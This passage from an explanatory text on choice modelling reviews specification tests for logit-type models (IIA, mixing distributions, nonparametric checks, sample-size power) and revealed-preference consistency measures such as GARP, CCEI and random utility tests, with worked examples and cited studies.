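In their simulations with 125 to 2,000 choices, this brought the false-alarm rate close to the intended level in nearly every case. The same procedure works for most of the tests in this section, and an analyst with a small sample should use it by default.

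### The wrong distribution of tastes

A mixed logit model lets coefficients vary, but the analyst has to assume a distribution for them, such as the normal. In *A practical test for the choice of mixing distribution*, Fosgerau and Bierlaire (2006) test the null hypothesis that this distribution is right. They multiply its density by a flexible curve with one to three extra parameters. If these parameters are all zero, the curve is flat and the distribution is unchanged. The analyst fits the model with and without the curve and compares twice the gain in log-likelihood with a chi-squared distribution that has one degree of freedom per extra parameter.

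The test was tried on simulated choices based on a Danish survey, in which 1,070 bus passengers each made about eight choices between faster and cheaper journeys. With one extra parameter and a 5% threshold, it rejected a wrong distribution in at least 99 of 100 data sets. It rejected a true lognormal distribution in 5 and a true normal distribution in 9, somewhat more than the 5 expected.

The passengers' real answers were harder to fit. The test rejected a normal distribution for the time coefficient. With one extra parameter, it did not reject a lognormal distribution, but with two it did, with a statistic of 81.5 against a threshold of 5.99. An analyst should therefore use two or three extra parameters, since one may be too few to detect a bad fit.

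Fosgerau and Bierlaire were testing how tastes vary, but when neither distribution fitted, they rightly suspected the utility function. They replaced it with one in which each passenger compares the price of saving time with her own value of time, both on a logarithmic scale. The log-likelihood rose from −4,154 to −3,732, a large improvement. The statistics for a normal distribution were still slightly above the 5% thresholds, but Fosgerau and Bierlaire chose not to reject it because their simulations had produced false alarms. That was a little generous, though the remaining misfit was clearly small.

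### Substitution between options

Under IIA, removing the tram from the menu should not change the odds of choosing the train over the bus. McFadden and Hausman (1984), in *Specification Tests for the Multinomial Logit Model*, use this to test the logit model without collecting new choices. The analyst fits the model to everyone, then drops the tram and all the people who chose it, and fits the model again. If the logit model is correct, the two sets of estimates differ only by chance. For one coefficient w, the statistic is

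H = (w from the subset − w from everyone)² / (variance in the subset − variance for everyone),

and H has one degree of freedom. With several coefficients, the analyst uses vectors and matrices, and the degrees of freedom equal the number of coefficients she compares.

Suppose ten extra minutes lower an option's βu by 0.40 in the full data and by 0.52 without the tram, with standard errors of 0.04 and 0.06. Then H = 0.12² / (0.06² − 0.04²) = 7.2, and she rejects IIA. But H depends heavily on the small difference in the denominator. If the subset's standard error had been 0.042, H would be 88. At 0.039 it would be −182, although a chi-squared variable cannot be negative. A negative value means that the calculation has failed, though analysts often treat it as support for IIA. It is safer to estimate the variance of the difference between the two coefficients directly, by refitting both models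 to many resampled data sets.

The test also needs features that vary between people or choices. If the model has only a constant for each option and everyone has the same options, dropping the tram leaves the ratio of train to bus riders unchanged, so the two fits agree exactly. The training company Statistical Horizons notes that any IIA test depends on which parameters the model includes, but that data can in principle contradict a multinomial logit even if everyone has the same options.

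*Testing for IIA in the Multinomial Logit Model* (Cheng and Long, 2007) simulated the three most commonly discussed IIA tests. According to *Fundamental Limits of Testing the Independence of Irrelevant Alternatives in Discrete Choice* (Seshadri and Ugander, 2020), the tests in those simulations often rejected data that satisfied IIA, even in extremely large samples, and often failed to reject data that violated it. *Testing for Independence of Irrelevant Alternatives* (Fry and Harris, 1998) ran six tests on sentencing decisions by British magistrates. Whether IIA was accepted depended on the test and even on which variant of it was used.

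*New Misspecification Tests for Multinomial Logit Models* (Fok and Paap, 2019) offers a better test, which does not require the analyst to decide which option to drop. If the logit model is correct, then among people who chose either the train or the bus, the choice between those two follows a two-option logit with the same coefficients, and likewise for every other pair. For each pair, the residuals multiplied by the features should therefore average zero. This gives more conditions than there are parameters, and the test checks whether one set of parameters can satisfy them all.

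They compared it with the Hausman–McFadden test and with a test by Kenneth Small and Cheng Hsiao, which splits the sample at random and compares likelihoods. The table shows how often each test rejected the logit model at the 5% level for choices among four options. The power figures are corrected for false rejections.

| True process | Test | 400 choices | 1,000 | 4,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
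| Logit (false alarms) | Hausman–McFadden | 15% | 15% | 11% | 8% |
| | Small–Hsiao | 7% | 6% | 5% | 5% |
| | All pairs | 4% | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Nested logit | Hausman–McFadden | 10% | 25% | 69% | 81% |
| | Small–Hsiao | 6% | 10% | 26% | 42% |
| | All pairs | 64% | 80% | 94% | 97% |
| Mixed logit | Hausman–McFadden | 5% | 7% | 24% | 49% |
| | Small–Hsiao | 5% | 5% | 9% | 15% |
| | All pairs | 8% | 16% | 45% | 66% |
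| Independent normal noise | Hausman–McFadden | 5% | 5% | 8% | 18% |
| | Small–Hsiao | 5% | 5% | 6% | 8% |
| | All pairs | 7% | 8% | 19% | 39% |

The test on all pairs is preferable, but it can still miss a misspecified model. In a survey of 1,000 people whose tastes vary as in the mixed logit simulation, it would do so about five times out of six. It also needs a reasonable number of people choosing each option, and Fok and Paap required at least 25.

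An analyst who suspects that some options are close substitutes can use a more focused test. A nested logit model groups these options together (the red and blue buses, for instance) and has a parameter that equals 1 if the ordinary logit is correct. McFadden and Hausman suggest testing whether the parameter equals 1 with any of the three classical methods. The test's weakness is that the analyst has to choose the groups in advance.

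The subset test does not apply directly to mixed logit models, because dropping everyone who chose the tram changes the mix of tastes among those who remain. Jinyong Hahn, Jerry Hausman and Josh Lustig published a generalisation for these models in 2020.

The menu may also be wrong. If a survey about fishing trips groups everything else a person could do as "stay at home", it may hide good substitutes such as another lake. DeShazo, Cameron and Saenz, in *Test of Choice Set Misspecification for Discrete Models of Consumer Choice*, generalise the logit model to test for this. The analyst needs information about the omitted substitutes but not about who chose them.

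### Errors of unknown form

Sometimes the analyst has recorded the right features but does not know which formula connects them to choice. The null hypothesis is then that the model's probabilities are correct at every combination of those features. Xu Zheng published a test of this hypothesis for discrete choice models in 2008.

The test compares the residuals of choices made in similar situations. If the model is correct, residuals from different choices are unrelated, so their products average zero. If the model underestimates the train's share for long journeys, residuals from two long journeys will usually both be positive, making their product positive. The analyst averages the products over all pairs of choices, giving more weight to pairs with similar features, and rejects the model if the average is too large.

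*Specification testing of discrete choice models* (Fosgerau, 2008) discusses using a nonparametric test to check a choice model's specification. Plotting the smoothed residuals, which are local averages over similar values of a feature, also helps because it shows where the formula fails.

*A Joint Specification Test for Response Probabilities in Unordered Multinomial Choice Models* (Iwasawa, 2015) extends the method to several options at once. The test calculates one average for each option except the last, and combines them into a statistic with one degree of freedom per average. Iwasawa ran simulations with three options and a linear logit model as the null hypothesis. With 50 choices and a bootstrap cut-off, the test rejected the linear model 81% to 96% of the time when it was badly wrong, and 24% to 41% of the time when it was less wrong. In a third case, the true model was so close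 to a linear logit that the test rejected the linear model no more often than if it had been correct, even with 100 choices. Iwasawa considers this acceptable, since the linear model may be a good approximation there.

The ranges come from different bandwidths, which determine how close two situations must be to count as similar. Nobody has a reliable rule for choosing the bandwidth in this test, so an analyst should fix it before looking at the results or report results for several bandwidths. Having many features is a bigger obstacle. Iwasawa used three, but with ten, hardly any two situations are similar, so the test has little to average. The test also cannot find a feature that nobody recorded.

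Other tests add up residuals over wide ranges of the features instead of smoothing them locally. They are better than smoothing at finding small, gradual errors but worse at finding abrupt ones, such as when the model misses a price above which people suddenly stop buying.

### What a rejection means

A rejection means the choices are unlikely to have come from the whole model, including its utility function, its noise distribution and its assumption that choices are independent. The analyst needs other evidence to decide which part is wrong.

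A group can fail an IIA test even if each member satisfies IIA. Suppose half of commuters prefer rail and give the train and the tram a utility of 2 and the bus 0. The other half give the bus 2 and the train and the tram 0. Everybody follows the logit rule with β = 1. When only the train and the bus are available, the group splits evenly, so the odds are 1. Adding the tram draws riders mostly from the train, because commuters who prefer rail like both equally. Now 29% take the train and 43% the bus, so the group's odds of train over bus fall to 0.68, although no individual's odds have changed.

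Correlated tastes within one person have the same effect. If a commuter dislikes traffic more on some days than others, her utilities for the red bus and the blue bus rise and fall together. Neither case is irrational. Even if the analyst observes the same people several times on each menu, a violation of IIA may reflect only these day-to-day changes in taste.

A test of the utility function can also reject a model when only its noise distribution is wrong. For the person who sometimes picks at random, the model's utility function is correct, but her choices respond less to a wide utility gap than the logit rule predicts. A test for diminishing sensitivity that adds the square of the gap again has about 80% power to reject the original model after 130 choices. With gaps of only 1 and 3, the analyst cannot tell diminishing sensitivity from trembles, because either one fits both choice rates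 exactly. A third, very wide gap would help, since trembles limit accuracy however wide the gap is.

Iwasawa (2015), in *Joint Specification Tests for Response Probabilities in Unordered Multinomial Choice Models*, gives a general reason why changing the utility formula can sometimes make up for the wrong noise distribution. A person's choice depends only on which option has the largest total of utility and noise, and applying the same increasing transformation to every total doesn't change which is largest. The model may therefore still predict well, but its β can be misleading, because β measures noise relative to the utility function the analyst has chosen.

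In a very large sample, the test will reject a model even for an unimportant error. The analyst should correct the error, refit the model and report how much β changes. If it goes from 1.09 to 1.12, she can probably ignore the error.

### Why a noisy chooser passes

If a person follows the logit rule and the utility function is right, every null hypothesis above is true of her choices, however low her β is, even if it is 0. She should fail each test only as often as its false-alarm rate allows. If β is low because the utility function omits something, the right test will detect the omission with enough data, provided the analyst has recorded the missing feature. Specification tests can therefore help the analyst interpret a low β.

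A researcher has to apply a specification test to each individual separately, or to a model that allows for differences between individuals. If ten people each follow the logit rule with a different rationality coefficient β, each should pass when tested separately, but a model that gives them all the same β is wrong and may fail.

Passing a specification test is weaker evidence for the model when β is low, because a missing feature z changes the log odds by βz and so leaves a weaker pattern in a noisier person's residuals. Suppose again that the true utility gap is x + z, where z is the weather, which the analyst recorded but left out of the model. The Lagrange multiplier test needs the following numbers of mornings for 80% power.

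| True β | Mornings needed |
|---|---|
| 3 | about 21 |
| 1 | about 44 |
| 0.3 | about 360 |
| 0.1 | about 3,150 |

For low values, halving β roughly quadruples the number of choices needed. With data from 100 mornings, an analyst can be confident that a fairly reliable commuter is not ignoring half of the model, but for a commuter with β = 0.1 she can barely check the utility function. She cannot tell from the fitted β alone which case she is in. She should therefore report a passed test together with its power, for example "no sign of a weather effect, with 80% power to detect one as strong as the effect of speed".

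### Choosing a sample size

For a simple design, the analyst can calculate the required number of choices by hand. She needs λ, the average amount each choice adds to the test statistic if the model is wrong in the way she suspects. For a likelihood-ratio test, λ is twice the Kullback–Leibler divergence per choice between the true process and the best-fitting version of the model. The required number is then about c/λ, where c depends on how many restrictions she tests. For 80% power at the 5% level, c takes these values.

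| Restrictions tested | c |
|---|---|
| 1 | 7.8 |
| 6 | 13.6 |
| 45 | about 29 |

There are six restrictions to test across all pairs of five cafés and 45 across all their menus. If the suspected error affects only one of the 45, testing all of them requires her to collect nearly four times as many choices as testing that one alone. A broad test is worthwhile only if she has no idea where the error is.

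The three cafés whose log odds did not add up give one restriction to test, and detecting the failure takes about 120 choices per pair. She needs a larger sample to detect the rail enthusiasts, about 500 people on each menu, because the odds fall only from 1 to 0.68. Seshadri and Ugander report that Luce made a similar calculation when he first proposed IIA and concluded that comparing the odds on a pair and on a triple would take thousands of observations.

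For anything more complicated, she can simulate. She picks the smallest error that would change her conclusion, generates choices from a model containing it, and runs the whole test on them, including any bootstrap. She repeats this a few hundred times and counts the rejections. If there are too few, she increases the sample or improves the questions. Choices with a predicted probability near 0.5 usually help most, because a small shift in log odds changes that probability about 25 times as much as it changes a probability of 0.99. The exception is trembles, which require easy questions to detect. If each person answers many questions, she should simulate whole people, since she learns little about how tastes vary in the population from further answers by the same 50 people.

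### The limits of testing IIA

These calculations assume that the analyst knows which kind of violation to look for. Seshadri and Ugander ask how many choices she needs if she does not know. They study the minimax error, which is the lowest worst-case error rate that any test can achieve.

They measure a violation by δ, the total variation distance between the true process and the closest logit process. This is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two processes give to the same set of outcomes, where an outcome is a menu and a choice from it. The test must accept every logit process and reject every process at least δ away from all of them. With n items, the number of choices must grow at least as fast as the following expressions, up to an unknown constant.

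| Menus in the data | Minimum growth in choices |
|---|---|
| All menus of two or more items | √n × 2^(n/2) / ((log n)^2.5 × δ²) |
| All pairs | n / δ² |
| One cycle of pairs | 1 / (n²δ²) |

The first expression grows exponentially with n. It becomes about 23 times as large when n rises from 10 to 20, and a further 860 times as large when n rises from 20 to 40. For pairs, doubling the number of items only doubles the bound.

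This is because IIA can fail in so many ways. Twenty items form more than a million menus, and people could depart from the logit rule differently on each. A general test has to check for all these departures at once, and chance variation in the many menus without a violation obscures the few that have one. In the general bound, the number of choices grows with √d, where d is the sum of the menu sizes. The classical chi-squared approach needs a number proportional to d, so better tests may exist.

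In a cycle, people compare a with b, b with c, and so on, until they compare the last item with a. The log odds around the cycle must add up to zero, which is a single restriction. The lower bound shrinks as the cycle gets longer, but a long cycle is not necessarily easy to test. The errors in the estimated log odds add up, so detecting a total that is off by a fixed amount takes more choices per pair. Seshadri and Ugander prove that no test can do better than their bounds, but they do not show that any test achieves them.

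The exponential bound applies to tests meant to detect every possible violation on every possible menu. Narrower tests need fewer people. An analyst who suspects that adding a tram reduces the train's share more than the bus's can test that one effect with a few hundred people per menu. If she only wants to predict choices between two items, she can test pairs and ignore larger menus, but she then has no evidence about choices among three or more items.

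### Testing comparisons of many items

*Minimax Hypothesis Testing for the Bradley-Terry-Luce Model* (Makur and Singh, 2024) provides a test of the Bradley–Terry–Luce model for pairwise comparisons. The model, often used to rank sports teams, gives each item i a positive score αᵢ, and item i beats item j with probability αᵢ/(αᵢ + αⱼ). This is the logit rule with αᵢ = exp(βuᵢ).

The null hypothesis is that one set of scores explains all the pairs. The analyst estimates the scores, uses them to estimate how far the observed winning rates are from the nearest set of rates that fits the model, and rejects the model if this distance is above a cut-off. The comparisons must connect all the items, directly or through other items, and the pattern of connections must meet some further conditions.

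With k comparisons of every pair of n items, the smallest typical deviation in winning probability that a test can reliably detect is proportional to 1/√(nk). Makur and Singh prove that no test can improve on this rate. In a rough calculation, the error in estimating the squared deviation for one pair is about 1/k. Averaging over roughly n² pairs divides this error by n, so a squared deviation becomes detectable once it exceeds about 1/(nk).

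With four times as many items and the same k, the analyst can therefore detect deviations half as large. She does not need more comparisons of each pair as the list grows, although the total number of comparisons rises with n². This result agrees with Seshadri and Ugander's bound, so their bound gives the right rate for pairs.

The rate does not determine the cut-off for a particular data set, so in experiments on synthetic and real data, Makur and Singh set it with a permutation method, which derives the cut-off from rearranged versions of the data. The test can also distinguish "i against j" from "j against i", so it can detect a home advantage in sport. It could likewise detect an advantage for the answer shown on the left in comparisons of chatbots.

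They also show that deviations of order 1/√n are enough to make a ranking by estimated scores disagree with a ranking by average winning rate (the Borda count). The test can detect deviations of about that size with a fixed number of comparisons per pair, so it is useful to anyone who publishes rankings.

It is less useful for interpreting β. Each item has its own free score, which would absorb a missing feature such as the friendly staff at café c. A rejection can again come from a mixture of tastes, as in Si's explanation of the snack comparisons. To test a utility function built from features, the analyst should compare it with the free scores in a likelihood-ratio test.

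### Matching the test to the suspected error

| Suspected error | Test | Data needed | What a rejection allows one to say |
|---|---|---|---|
| A recorded feature is missing or has the wrong shape | Lagrange multiplier or likelihood ratio | The feature itself | Choices vary with this feature, or something related to it, in a way the model omits |
| β changes with difficulty or experience | Lagrange multiplier, with the fitted gap multiplied by difficulty or experience | A measure of difficulty or experience | One β does not fit all choices, or the utility function is wrong in a way that looks similar |
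| People have different coefficients | Information matrix test with bootstrap | Features with several values, preferably several choices per person | The residuals vary too much or too little, because of differences in taste, trembles or another error |
| Tastes follow the wrong distribution | Fosgerau and Bierlaire's test | Several choices per person | The distribution does not fit with this utility function |
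| Some options are close substitutes | Fok and Paap's test on all pairs, or a nested logit | At least three options, with features that vary | The logit pattern of substitution fails in these data, not that anyone is irrational |
| The menu omits relevant options | DeShazo and colleagues' test | Features of the omitted options | The assumed menu is too narrow |
| The formula is wrong in an unknown way | Zheng's or Iwasawa's test with bootstrap | A few recorded features and many similar situations | The recorded features predict the residuals |
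| No single score per item explains the comparisons | Makur and Singh's test | Repeated comparisons that connect all items | The Bradley–Terry–Luce model fails, for individuals or only for the group |

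## Testing consistency without assuming a utility function

The specification tests in the previous section assume a formula for utility. When such a test rejects the model, another formula might still fit, so the analyst cannot conclude that the person is inconsistent. With a revealed preference test, she can check whether any utility function could explain the choices.

### Cycles in budget choices

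Economists usually apply these tests to purchases. A shopper who buys one bundle of goods when she could have afforded another reveals that she likes the first at least as much. If the other bundle was strictly cheaper, she must like the first one more, because she could have bought the other and had money left for extra goods. The generalised axiom of revealed preference (GARP) rules out cycles in which any of these preferences is strict. If a chain of purchases reveals that bundle x is at least as good as bundle y, no purchase may reveal that y is strictly better than x.

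Suppose a person buys 2 units of one good and 4 of another, written (2, 4), when the goods' prices are 1 and 2. When the prices are 2 and 1, she buys (4, 2).

| Prices | Cost of (2, 4) | Cost of (4, 2) |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 2) | 10 (bought) | 8 |
| (2, 1) | 8 | 10 (bought) |

Each time, she spent 10 when she could have bought the other bundle for 8. If more of a good is always better, her purchases imply that each bundle is strictly better than the other, and no utility function can represent that.

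Sydney Afriat proved in 1967 that cycles are the only obstacle. If n purchases satisfy GARP, the analyst can find a utility level Uᵢ and a positive number λᵢ (the value of an extra dollar) for each purchase, such that

Uⱼ ≤ Uᵢ + λᵢ × (cost of bundle j at prices i − cost of bundle i at prices i)

for every pair of purchases. From these numbers she can build a continuous, increasing utility function that fits every purchase exactly. The function has two parameters per purchase, so, as Halevy, Persitz and Zrill (2016), in *Parametric Recoverability of Preferences*, observe, it is hard to learn much about a person's tastes from it. Its value is as a proof that some utility function fits.

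### Measuring the size of a violation

GARP makes no allowance for noise, so a single mistake can violate it. Analysts therefore measure how badly a person violates it. The most common measure is the critical cost efficiency index (CCEI), also due to Afriat. The analyst multiplies every budget by the same factor, at most 1, and counts a bundle as affordable only if it fits within the reduced budget. The CCEI is the largest factor that removes all cycles. In the example, each budget must shrink from 10 to 8 before the other bundle stops being strictly cheaper, so the index is 0.8 and the inconsistency is 0.2.

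Other indices give quite different numbers for the same two purchases.

| Index | What it measures | Value |
|---|---|---|
| CCEI | Largest common budget factor that removes all cycles | 0.8 |
| Varian, averaged | Smallest average cut when each budget can shrink separately | 0.1 |
| Houtman–Maks | Largest share of purchases that satisfies GARP | 50% |
| Money pump | Share of spending a trader could extract | 20% |
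| Minimum cost | Cheapest way to remove comparisons until no cycle is left, as a share of spending | 10% |

In the money pump, a trader buys each bundle at the prices where it costs 8 and sells it to her at the prices where she pays 10. The trader makes 4 on sales of 20.

A violation need not be a mistake. If the goods are soup and ice cream and the weather changed between the two purchases, she may have chosen perfectly both times. The analyst would then be missing a feature, the weather, as with Bea's bus rides. *Inference of Preference Heterogeneity from Choice Data* (Liang, 2016) proposes jointly minimising the number of preferences and the number of unexplained choices. She could have two preferences and have made no errors, or one preference and have made one error, and two purchases are too few to tell which. If there were many purchases and two preferences explained nearly all of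 them, two preferences would be the more believable account.

### Splitting misfit into inconsistency and misspecification

An analyst who has a utility function in mind can measure its misfit in the same units. For each purchase, she finds the cheapest bundle that gives the same utility under that function as the one the person bought. The difference in cost, divided by what the person spent, is the share of spending wasted if the function is right.

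Under equal-share Cobb–Douglas utility, √(x₁x₂), a person spends half her money on each good, and the bundles (2, 4) and (4, 2) give equal utility. At prices (1, 2), she spent 10 on (2, 4), but the cheapest bundle with the same utility is (4, 2), which costs 8. Under this function, she wasted 20% of her spending on each of the two purchases. Perfect-complements utility, min(x₁, x₂), describes goods such as left and right shoes. Under it, (2, 2) gives the same utility as (2, 4) and costs only 6, so she wasted 40% each time.

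Halevy and colleagues prove that the lowest misfit any reasonable utility function can approach equals the inconsistency index. They can therefore write

total misfit = inconsistency + misspecification,

where inconsistency depends only on the choices, and misspecification is the extra misfit from restricting attention to one function or family of functions. If the analyst measures misfit by the largest waste on any purchase, inconsistency is 1 minus the CCEI, or 0.2. The Cobb–Douglas misfit of 0.2 is then all inconsistency. The perfect-complements misfit is 0.4, of which 0.2 is misspecification.

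The split changes if she averages the waste instead.

| Utility function | Waste measured by | Total misfit | Inconsistency | Misspecification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cobb–Douglas | Largest | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Cobb–Douglas | Average | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Perfect complements | Largest | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Perfect complements | Average | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.3 |

If the analyst averages across purchases, she needs to attribute error to only one purchase to remove the cycle, while fitting Cobb–Douglas utility means attributing error to both. If she reports the split, she should therefore say how she combined the purchases.

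The names of the two parts overstate what they measure. Suppose someone with equal-share Cobb–Douglas tastes faces prices (1, 1) and measures out her purchases carelessly. With a budget of 10 she buys (7, 3), and with 20 she buys (6, 14). Cobb–Douglas utility has a misfit of about 8%. There is no cycle, because she could not afford the larger bundle with the smaller budget, so the whole 8% counts as misspecification even though the utility function is exactly right. Because noise counts as inconsistency only when it creates a cycle, the measured inconsistency is best read as a lower bound on the noise, and the misspecification as an upper bound on the error due to the formula. Halevy and colleagues describe adding a random component as an important next step.

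### The split in an experiment

Halevy and colleagues tested their approach on 203 people, mostly undergraduates, who each divided money between two assets on 22 budget lines. A coin toss decided which asset paid out. The model allowed people to give the better payoff more or less weight than its 50% probability. Of the 203 people, 92 made choices that satisfied GARP exactly.

The researchers could measure inconsistency reliably for 200 people. Misspecification was at most 5% of spending for 136 of them, but it made up more than 90% of the total misfit for 149 and at least half for all 200. Taken at face value, these results mean that the formula caused far more of the misfit than the choosers did, but some of the misfit attributed to the formula must be noise that happened not to create a cycle. Assuming that people weight the payoffs by their true chances, as expected utility theory does,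 raised misspecification by less than 10% for 80 of the 196 people the researchers could assess.

The number of GARP violations is a poor guide to how well a particular model fits a person's choices, as two people from an earlier experiment by Syngjoo Choi and co-authors show. One made 50 choices without violating GARP, but the model's misfit was 13.2%. The other violated GARP 114 times, but the misfit was only 5.6%, about half of which came from inconsistency.

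In a second stage, Halevy and colleagues compared two ways of estimating the model's parameters. One minimised wasted money, and the other minimised the distance between the predicted bundle and the one the person bought. A computer calculated both sets of estimates immediately, then gave each person nine new choices for which they gave different predictions. Minimising waste predicted 54% of the 1,827 choices correctly, against 50% for guessing. For 103 people, one method predicted more than two thirds of their choices, and for 61 of them it was the waste method. The advantage was larger, at 62.5%, among the 29 people whom both methods classed as seeking some risk. Such people avoid the middle of a budget line, so a predicted bundle can be close to the one they bought and still be much less appealing to them. The overall gain was small, but it was measured on choices that weren't used to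 fit the model.

### What an index cannot do

Some data sets are exactly on the border of consistency. At prices (2, 1) a person buys (4, 4) for 12, and at prices (1, 2) she buys (2, 5), also for 12. On the first occasion (2, 5) would have cost only 9, and on the second (4, 4) would have cost exactly 12, so she violates GARP. If her first purchase had been (3.99, 4.02), it would have cost 12.03 on the second occasion, more than she spent, and there would be no violation.

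In *Goodness-of-fit and utility estimation*, Chen, Lanier and Quah (2024) use this example to prove that no index can be both accurate and continuous. An accurate index is zero only when some continuous, increasing utility function fits the data exactly, so it must jump when 4 becomes 3.99. A continuous index cannot jump, so it must give the violation a perfect score. Under the CCEI and Varian's index, which are continuous, the person counts as fully consistent. Under the Houtman–Maks index, which is accurate, the analyst must discard one of the two purchases. The choice of index can therefore decide the result in borderline data, and they see no principled way to say which kind is better. They show that a perfect score on the continuous indices means an arbitrarily small change in the purchases would make them consistent. For narrower classes of utility function, such as expected utility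 with risk aversion, an index can be both accurate and continuous.

Their other result is that, for most of the usual indices, there may be no continuous, increasing utility function with the lowest misfit. In the two-purchase example, the average waste can get arbitrarily close to 10% but never reach it. To fit the purchase of (4, 2) perfectly, a function must rate it strictly above (2, 4). Some bundle slightly cheaper than (4, 2) is then also rated above (2, 4), so the waste on the purchase of (2, 4) is always more than 20%. Halevy and colleagues avoid this estimation problem by searching only a family of functions with a few parameters.

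To compare bundles without a best-fitting utility function, Chen, Lanier and Quah call one bundle robustly preferred to another if every function that fits better than some threshold ranks it at least as high. They applied this definition to American households' drink purchases, asking how much more of other drinks would compensate a household for 25% less soda. The answers were broadly similar whether they measured fit with the Afriat, Varian or Houtman–Maks index, and the ranges were narrowest with Varian's.

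Allen and Rehbeck (2020), in *Counterfactual and Welfare Analysis with an Approximate Model*, account for a model's misfit when making predictions. They use a model in which each dollar left over has the same value, and find the smallest amount ε such that every purchase is within ε of the best available. For the two purchases above, ε is 2. They assume that people will also fall short by at most ε at new prices, which gives a range of predictions rather than a single one. In their data on petrol purchases, the error was small and the ranges for consumers' welfare were surprisingly narrow. The assumption is hardest to defend when the new prices are far from any in the data.

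### Power and measurement error

A person can violate GARP only where budget lines cross. If her income rises while relative prices stay the same, each budget contains the last one, and she cannot violate GARP as long as she spends each budget in full. Passing the test is then no evidence that her choices are consistent.

In 1987, Stephen Bronars suggested measuring a test's power against someone who chooses at random. The two budget lines in the example cross at about (3.3, 3.3), and one third of each line lies inside the other budget. A violation requires a purchase from that third on both lines. Someone who picks points uniformly along each line will do this one time in nine, so the test has 11% power. With ten such pairs of budgets, the test would detect a violation at least 69% of the time. Halevy and colleagues chose their 22 lines to overlap enough for a powerful test.

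A test's power against a random chooser overstates its power to detect noise in most people's choices, because most people are less noisy than that. A person with equal-share tastes aims for (5, 2.5) at prices (1, 2), and for (2.5, 5) at prices (2, 1). If she misses by up to 1.5 units of the good she buys more of, her choices never fall on the part of either budget line where a violation is possible. A CCEI near 1 is therefore compatible with substantial noise, and an analyst should not read it as evidence of a high β. The analyst can estimate power for the noise she has in mind by simulation, as in the previous section.

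Errors in the data can instead make the standard test reject too often. A forgotten coupon or a misreported quantity can create a cycle that was not in the shopper's actual choices. Aguiar and Kashaev (2017), in *Stochastic Revealed Preferences with Measurement Error*, demonstrate this problem by simulation and build a statistical test that requires only an assumption about the average error. In data from a well-known experiment, the standard test rejects utility maximisation for most participants. Aguiar and Kashaev could not reject utility maximisation when they assumed that participants misperceived prices by amounts that average zero. They strongly rejected it when they assumed that participants saw prices correctly but made random slips in carrying out their choices. The result therefore depends on where the noise is assumed to enter. The test's weak assumption makes it widely usable,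 but also makes it easier for inconsistent choices to pass.

### Consistency across settings

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How General Are Measures of Choice Consistency?*, found no correlation between how consistently people chose in an experiment and how consistently they bought food. They invited 1,055 customers of a Chinese supermarket chain to make 22 choices between risky portfolios, and compared the consistency scores with those from 24 months of the same people's meat and vegetable purchases. The result was the same for all four consistency indices they used. Researchers often treat a high score as a sign that someone makes good decisions in general, and this result is evidence against doing so.

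The scores agreed better within a setting. In an experiment, another 302 customers made choices about risk, food and sharing money, and their scores on the three tasks were moderately correlated. In the supermarket, correlations between types of food and between periods were generally low, though they were higher when the researchers assumed more about preferences.

The researchers suggest that consistency may consist of several skills. The supermarket data could also partly explain the weak correlation. The researchers had to combine each customer's monthly purchases into one quantity and one average price per category, and they found that season, discounts and time of day affected the scores. A score that barely correlates with itself from one period to the next cannot correlate strongly with anything else. Either way, an analyst should not use a person's score from a portfolio experiment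 to decide whether her low β in the supermarket reflects carelessness.

### Regularity

GARP applies to definite choices. For choice probabilities, the most basic condition is regularity, which means that adding an option cannot raise the share of an option already on the menu. Regularity holds in every random utility model because each person takes whichever option has the highest total utility at that moment, so a new option can only take people away from the old ones.

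Regularity is much weaker than IIA, the logit property that the previous section's tests examine. Adding McFadden's second bicycle leaves the pony's share unchanged, which violates IIA but not regularity. Logit, probit and mixed logit all imply regularity, so a violation rules out all three, for any β and any utilities that do not depend on the menu. It does not prove that people are irrational, since an inattentive chooser may learn something from the new option, as in Matějka and McKay's model.

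*A specification test for discrete choice models* (Chicu and Masten, 2013) turns regularity into a test for data in which people face different menus. The null hypothesis is that adding options to a menu does not increase the share of people who choose any of the original options. Because there may be many pairs of menus to compare, Chicu and Masten use a multiple-testing procedure that also identifies the menus responsible for a violation. They apply the test to the 1896 election for the US House of Representatives and reject commonly used models of voting.

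A test like this needs menus that differ for reasons unrelated to tastes. If a third party runs mainly where one of the other two is already popular, the popular party will have a larger share in three-way races than in two-way races, even if every voter satisfies regularity. In an experiment, the analyst can avoid this problem by assigning menus at random. To detect a rise in the train's share from 50% to 60% after a tram is added, she needs about 300 people per menu for 80% power in a one-sided test at the 5% level.

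### Testing random utility

With three options, choice probabilities that satisfy regularity on every menu always fit some random utility model. With four or more, they must also meet other conditions. An analyst can check all the conditions together by listing every possible ranking of the options and testing whether some mixture of people with these rankings would produce the observed shares. The list grows quickly, from 6 rankings for three options to more than 3.6 million for ten.

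Yuichi Kitamura and Jörg Stoye published a version for budget choices in 2018. It needs only the distribution of purchases on each budget, so different people can face different budgets. The analyst cuts each budget line into pieces where it crosses the others, then lists every combination of pieces, one from each budget, that a consistent person could choose. The analyst then finds the mixture of these combinations that comes closest to the observed shares, and uses a bootstrap to judge whether the remaining distance is larger than chance would explain.

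In the two-budget example, a consistent person can buy from the inner third of one line or of the other, but not both. The only restriction on the population is therefore that the shares of people buying from each inner third cannot add up to more than 100%. If everyone chose at random, each share would be 33%, and the population would pass with a total of 67%. A GARP test on each individual would catch one in nine of them. When the same people choose repeatedly, the analyst should test them individually before pooling.

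The list of types also grows very quickly with the number of budgets. Ok and Tserenjigmid point out that the problem is NP-hard, which means no known method can solve every large case in a reasonable time. They add that distance from random utility would be a poor measure of rationality anyway, as their example of a coin-tossing politician shows.

### Residual behaviour

Rejecting a model does not tell the analyst how much of the data it can still explain. Jose Apesteguia and Miguel Ballester proposed a way to measure this in 2021. As Nascimento (2023), in *Bounded arbitrage and nearly rational behavior*, sets it out, they write the observed choice probabilities as

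P = (1 − ε)Q + εR,

where Q comes from the model and already includes the randomness it predicts, and R is unstructured residual behaviour. The analyst looks for the version of the model that makes ε as small as possible. Since R cannot contain negative probabilities, the share explained by a given Q is the smallest ratio P/Q over all options and menus, up to a maximum of 1.

The earlier person with β = 3 and 10% trembles chooses the better option 90.7% of the time at a utility gap of 1 and 95.0% at a gap of 3. A logit model with β = 3 explains 95% of her behaviour. The residual is 5% rather than 10% because half of her random picks land on the better option. Maximum likelihood gave a β of only 1.40, whereas here any β between about 2.2 and 3 explains roughly 95% of her behaviour. The method therefore removes most of the bias from trembles but does not identify a single value of β.

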